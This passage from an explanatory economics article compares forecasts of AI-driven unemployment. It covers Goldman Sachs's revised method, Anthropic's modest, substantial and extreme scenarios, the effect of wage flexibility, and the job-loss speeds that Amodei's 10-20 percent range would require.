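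Much of the July increase seems to come from a new method. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* reports that the bank used to start from the number of people unemployed at one time and now counts everyone who leaves a job because of AI. The bank now assumes that each 1 percent of productivity growth from technology adds 0.5 to 0.6 percent to job destruction over two years. If it still expects a 15 percent productivity gain, that comes to 7.5 to 9 percent of jobs.

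Briggs still expects unemployment to rise by less than a percentage point if the losses are spread over ten years and most people find work within a year. Nine percent over ten years is 0.9 percent of workers a year, and if each of them is out of work for a full year, unemployment is 0.9 points higher.

Goldman's figure of 15 million displaced workers is higher than the 13 million who, by ITIF's high count, would lose their jobs if half of entry-level white-collar work disappeared. A forecaster can therefore accept job losses as large as those Amodei predicts and still expect unemployment of about 5 percent.

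Goldman's forecast rests on an assumption that Amodei rejects. AEI, a Washington think tank, reports that Goldman doubts unemployment would stay permanently high if people remained better than machines at some of the work. The bank's evidence is mostly historical, and includes the overstated claim that 60 percent of workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Its half-point figure is a reasonable estimate of AI's effect on unemployment if AI spread at an ordinary pace and people found new work as they did before, but it is not evidence that either condition will hold.

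Goldman Sachs' own figures show a small effect so far. *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) estimates that AI reduced job growth by about 16,000 a month over the previous year and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues build on the task model by adding a labor market in which changing occupation is difficult. They divide workers into two groups. Knowledge workers, about 62 percent of the total, have management, professional, sales and office jobs, including teaching and nursing. AI can do some of their tasks, but it cannot do the work of the other group, which includes electricians, cooks and cleaners, because the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics.

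As AI takes over knowledge work, output rises and the growing economy needs more workers in other occupations. Displaced knowledge workers can look for jobs both in knowledge work and outside it, but they are much less likely to get one outside it. Unemployment rises when knowledge workers lose jobs faster than other occupations hire them.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
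|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Portion of that work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Knowledge jobs compared with mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
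| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The extreme scenario's inputs give a productivity gain of about 14 percent under Acemoglu's formula. That is about 20 times his own result, because in that scenario AI does more than six times as much of the economy's work as he assumed and saves about three times as much on each task.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and write that none of the three can be ruled out today. They also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI, and ran the model on the answers of those who replied to every question. The median result was 4.6 percent unemployment, the same as in the substantial scenario. About one respondent in ten had views that matched the extreme scenario, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model.

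### What the 14 percent counts

*A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026), an NPR story carried by Michigan Public, reports that nearly 14 percent of workers lose their jobs to AI in the extreme scenario, and fewer than half of them find new ones. The 14 percent figure is easy to mistake for the scenario's unemployment rate, which is 11.9 percent.

The two figures are consistent. Knowledge jobs fall by 21.5 percent, a loss of about 22 million jobs, or about 13 percent of all jobs. Unemployment rises about 8 points above its normal level of 3.8 percent, so of every 13 people displaced, about 5 have found other work by 2030. Not all of the lost jobs are layoffs, because some are positions that employers left empty when people quit.

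An unemployment rate of 11.9 percent is near the bottom of Amodei's range. But the model treats all knowledge workers alike, so it can't be used to test his claim that entry-level jobs will go first. In the model, AI also doesn't affect the size of the labor force, so unemployment is higher than it would be if some displaced workers retired or stopped looking for work. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected many to do so.

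The model also leaves out how reduced spending would make unemployment worse. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, points out that it calculates GDP from what the economy can produce, without accounting for whether people can afford to buy it. If 22 million people lost their jobs and cut their spending, more layoffs would follow, but Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot produce this spiral. The model also has no government response, which could limit the damage.

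Some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Its growth rate of 15 percent a year is the hardest part to believe. Nolan reports that Imas and Ben Moll, another economist, dismiss predictions of double-digit growth in the next decade. Moll argues that such growth would require automation to spread far faster than it ever has, people to keep spending on whatever AI made cheap, and AI to start improving itself.

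Doubts about growth do little to rule out job losses. Under the extreme scenario's assumptions, the report's formula implies that about 15 percent of workers would eventually have to leave knowledge work. If the productivity gain on each task were as small as in the substantial scenario, growth would be much lower, but 14 percent would still have to leave. Other inputs matter far more. The share would fall to 8 percent if AI could affect 30 percent of tasks instead of half, to 9 percent if people used AI for 40 percent of the work it could do instead of 60 percent, or to 10 percent if AI created one new human task for every four it automated.

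### Lower pay or fewer jobs

How many of these people become unemployed depends on how quickly pay falls. When demand for knowledge workers drops, either they accept lower pay or fewer of them have jobs. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with the same AI but different assumptions about pay. Employers would keep everyone if pay fell far enough, and the first column shows how much of the gap between actual pay and that level remains after a year.

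| Gap in pay left after a year | Knowledge workers' pay compared with no AI | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | −42.2% | 3.1% |
| 50% (the report's choice) | −11.5% | 11.9% |
| 75% | −2.9% | 13.9% |
| 90% | +2.8% | 15.2% |

If pay is fully flexible, AI that does almost half of all knowledge work leaves unemployment lower than it was in 2026, but knowledge workers earn 42 percent less than they would have without AI. This result quantifies the standard prediction that very capable AI would lead to low pay rather than mass unemployment. It also means that the 11.9 percent figure depends as much on a judgment about how flexible pay is as on a judgment about AI.

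The evidence on pay is mixed. Employers rarely cut the pay of people they keep, which suggests a figure near 90 percent, but new hires' pay adjusts quickly. Korinek and colleagues chose 50 percent partly because a large, visible shock should make people more willing to accept pay cuts. They concede that economists haven't agreed on a value.

In the extreme scenario, workers as a whole earn about as much as they would have without AI, because people outside knowledge work gain nearly as much as knowledge workers lose. Almost all of the extra output goes to owners of capital.

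### The inputs side by side

| Forecast | Work or workers affected | Years | Time to find new work | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 4.6% of tasks | 10 | Not modeled | No forecast |
| Goldman Sachs, 2025 | 6–7% of workers displaced | About 10 | Effect gone after two years | Up 0.5 points |
| Goldman Sachs, July 2026 | 9% of workers displaced | 10 | Within a year for most | Up less than 1 point |
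| Anthropic, substantial | 2.5% of workers displaced | 3.5 | About 6 months | 4.6% |
| Anthropic, extreme | 13% of workers displaced | 3.5 | About 13 months | 11.9% |
| Amodei | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs | 1–5 | Not stated | 10–20% |

The times for Anthropic's scenarios are for someone changing occupation. They use the report's own conversion, in which a normal search takes three months.

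Goldman's July forecast is simple enough to show what each input does, using the same relation between job losses and search time as before:

extra unemployment = (share of workers displaced ÷ years) × average search in years

The table starts from Goldman's figures and replaces them one at a time with the extreme scenario's. It sets the average job search at 2.2 years, the length at which this formula reproduces the scenario's 8 points of extra unemployment.

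| Inputs | Extra unemployment |
|---|---|
| Goldman: 9% displaced, 10 years, 1-year search | 0.9 points |
| 13% displaced | 1.3 points |
| 2.2-year search | 2.0 points |
| 3.5 years | 2.6 points |
| All three changes | 8 points |

The extreme scenario adds about nine times as much unemployment as Goldman's forecast. Faster job losses account for a factor of 2.9, longer job searches for 2.2, and the larger number of displaced workers for only 1.4. Thirteen percent was even within the range that Goldman considered possible in 2025.

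The comparison probably understates how much speed matters. The extreme scenario departs from the milder ones mostly after 2027, so many of the people it displaces have had little time to find other work by 2030. Because the formula spreads the losses evenly, it attributes part of this unemployment to slow searching. Faster losses also make searches longer.

### What would produce 10 to 20 percent

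Neither Korinek and colleagues' report nor Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework derives Amodei's range. Anthropic writes in the framework that "we cannot know today which scenario will unfold".

The same formula gives the share of the labor force that AI would have to displace to raise unemployment from 4.3 percent to 10 or 20 percent, the ends of the range. The table shows the results.

| Losses spread over | Average search | For 10% unemployment | For 20% unemployment |
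|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 year | 11% | 31% |
| 2 years | 2 years | 6% | 16% |
| 5 years | 1 year | 29% | 79% |
| 5 years | 2 years | 14% | 39% |

By ITIF's count, half of entry-level white-collar jobs equals at most about 7.6 percent of the labor force. Losing that many jobs could bring 10 percent unemployment if the losses happened within about 16 months and people searched for work for a year, or within about two years and eight months if they searched for two years. If the losses were spread over the full five years, unemployment would stay well below 10 percent. Amodei's two predictions are therefore consistent only if the job losses happen quickly or if AI also displaces many people who are not in entry-level jobs.

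For unemployment to reach 20 percent, AI would have to displace at least 16 percent of the labor force even in the fastest case shown, which is more than in Anthropic's extreme scenario. Gizmodo reported that the interactive model's most extreme settings produce nearly 30 percent unemployment, in an economy 50 percent larger than today's.

In May 2025 Amodei imagined 20 percent of people without jobs while the economy grew by 10 percent a year. Anthropic's extreme scenario has lower unemployment and faster growth. To match his figures, AI would have to take over even more work than in that scenario but save less money on each task. Acemoglu and Restrepo consider this kind of mediocre automation the worst for workers.
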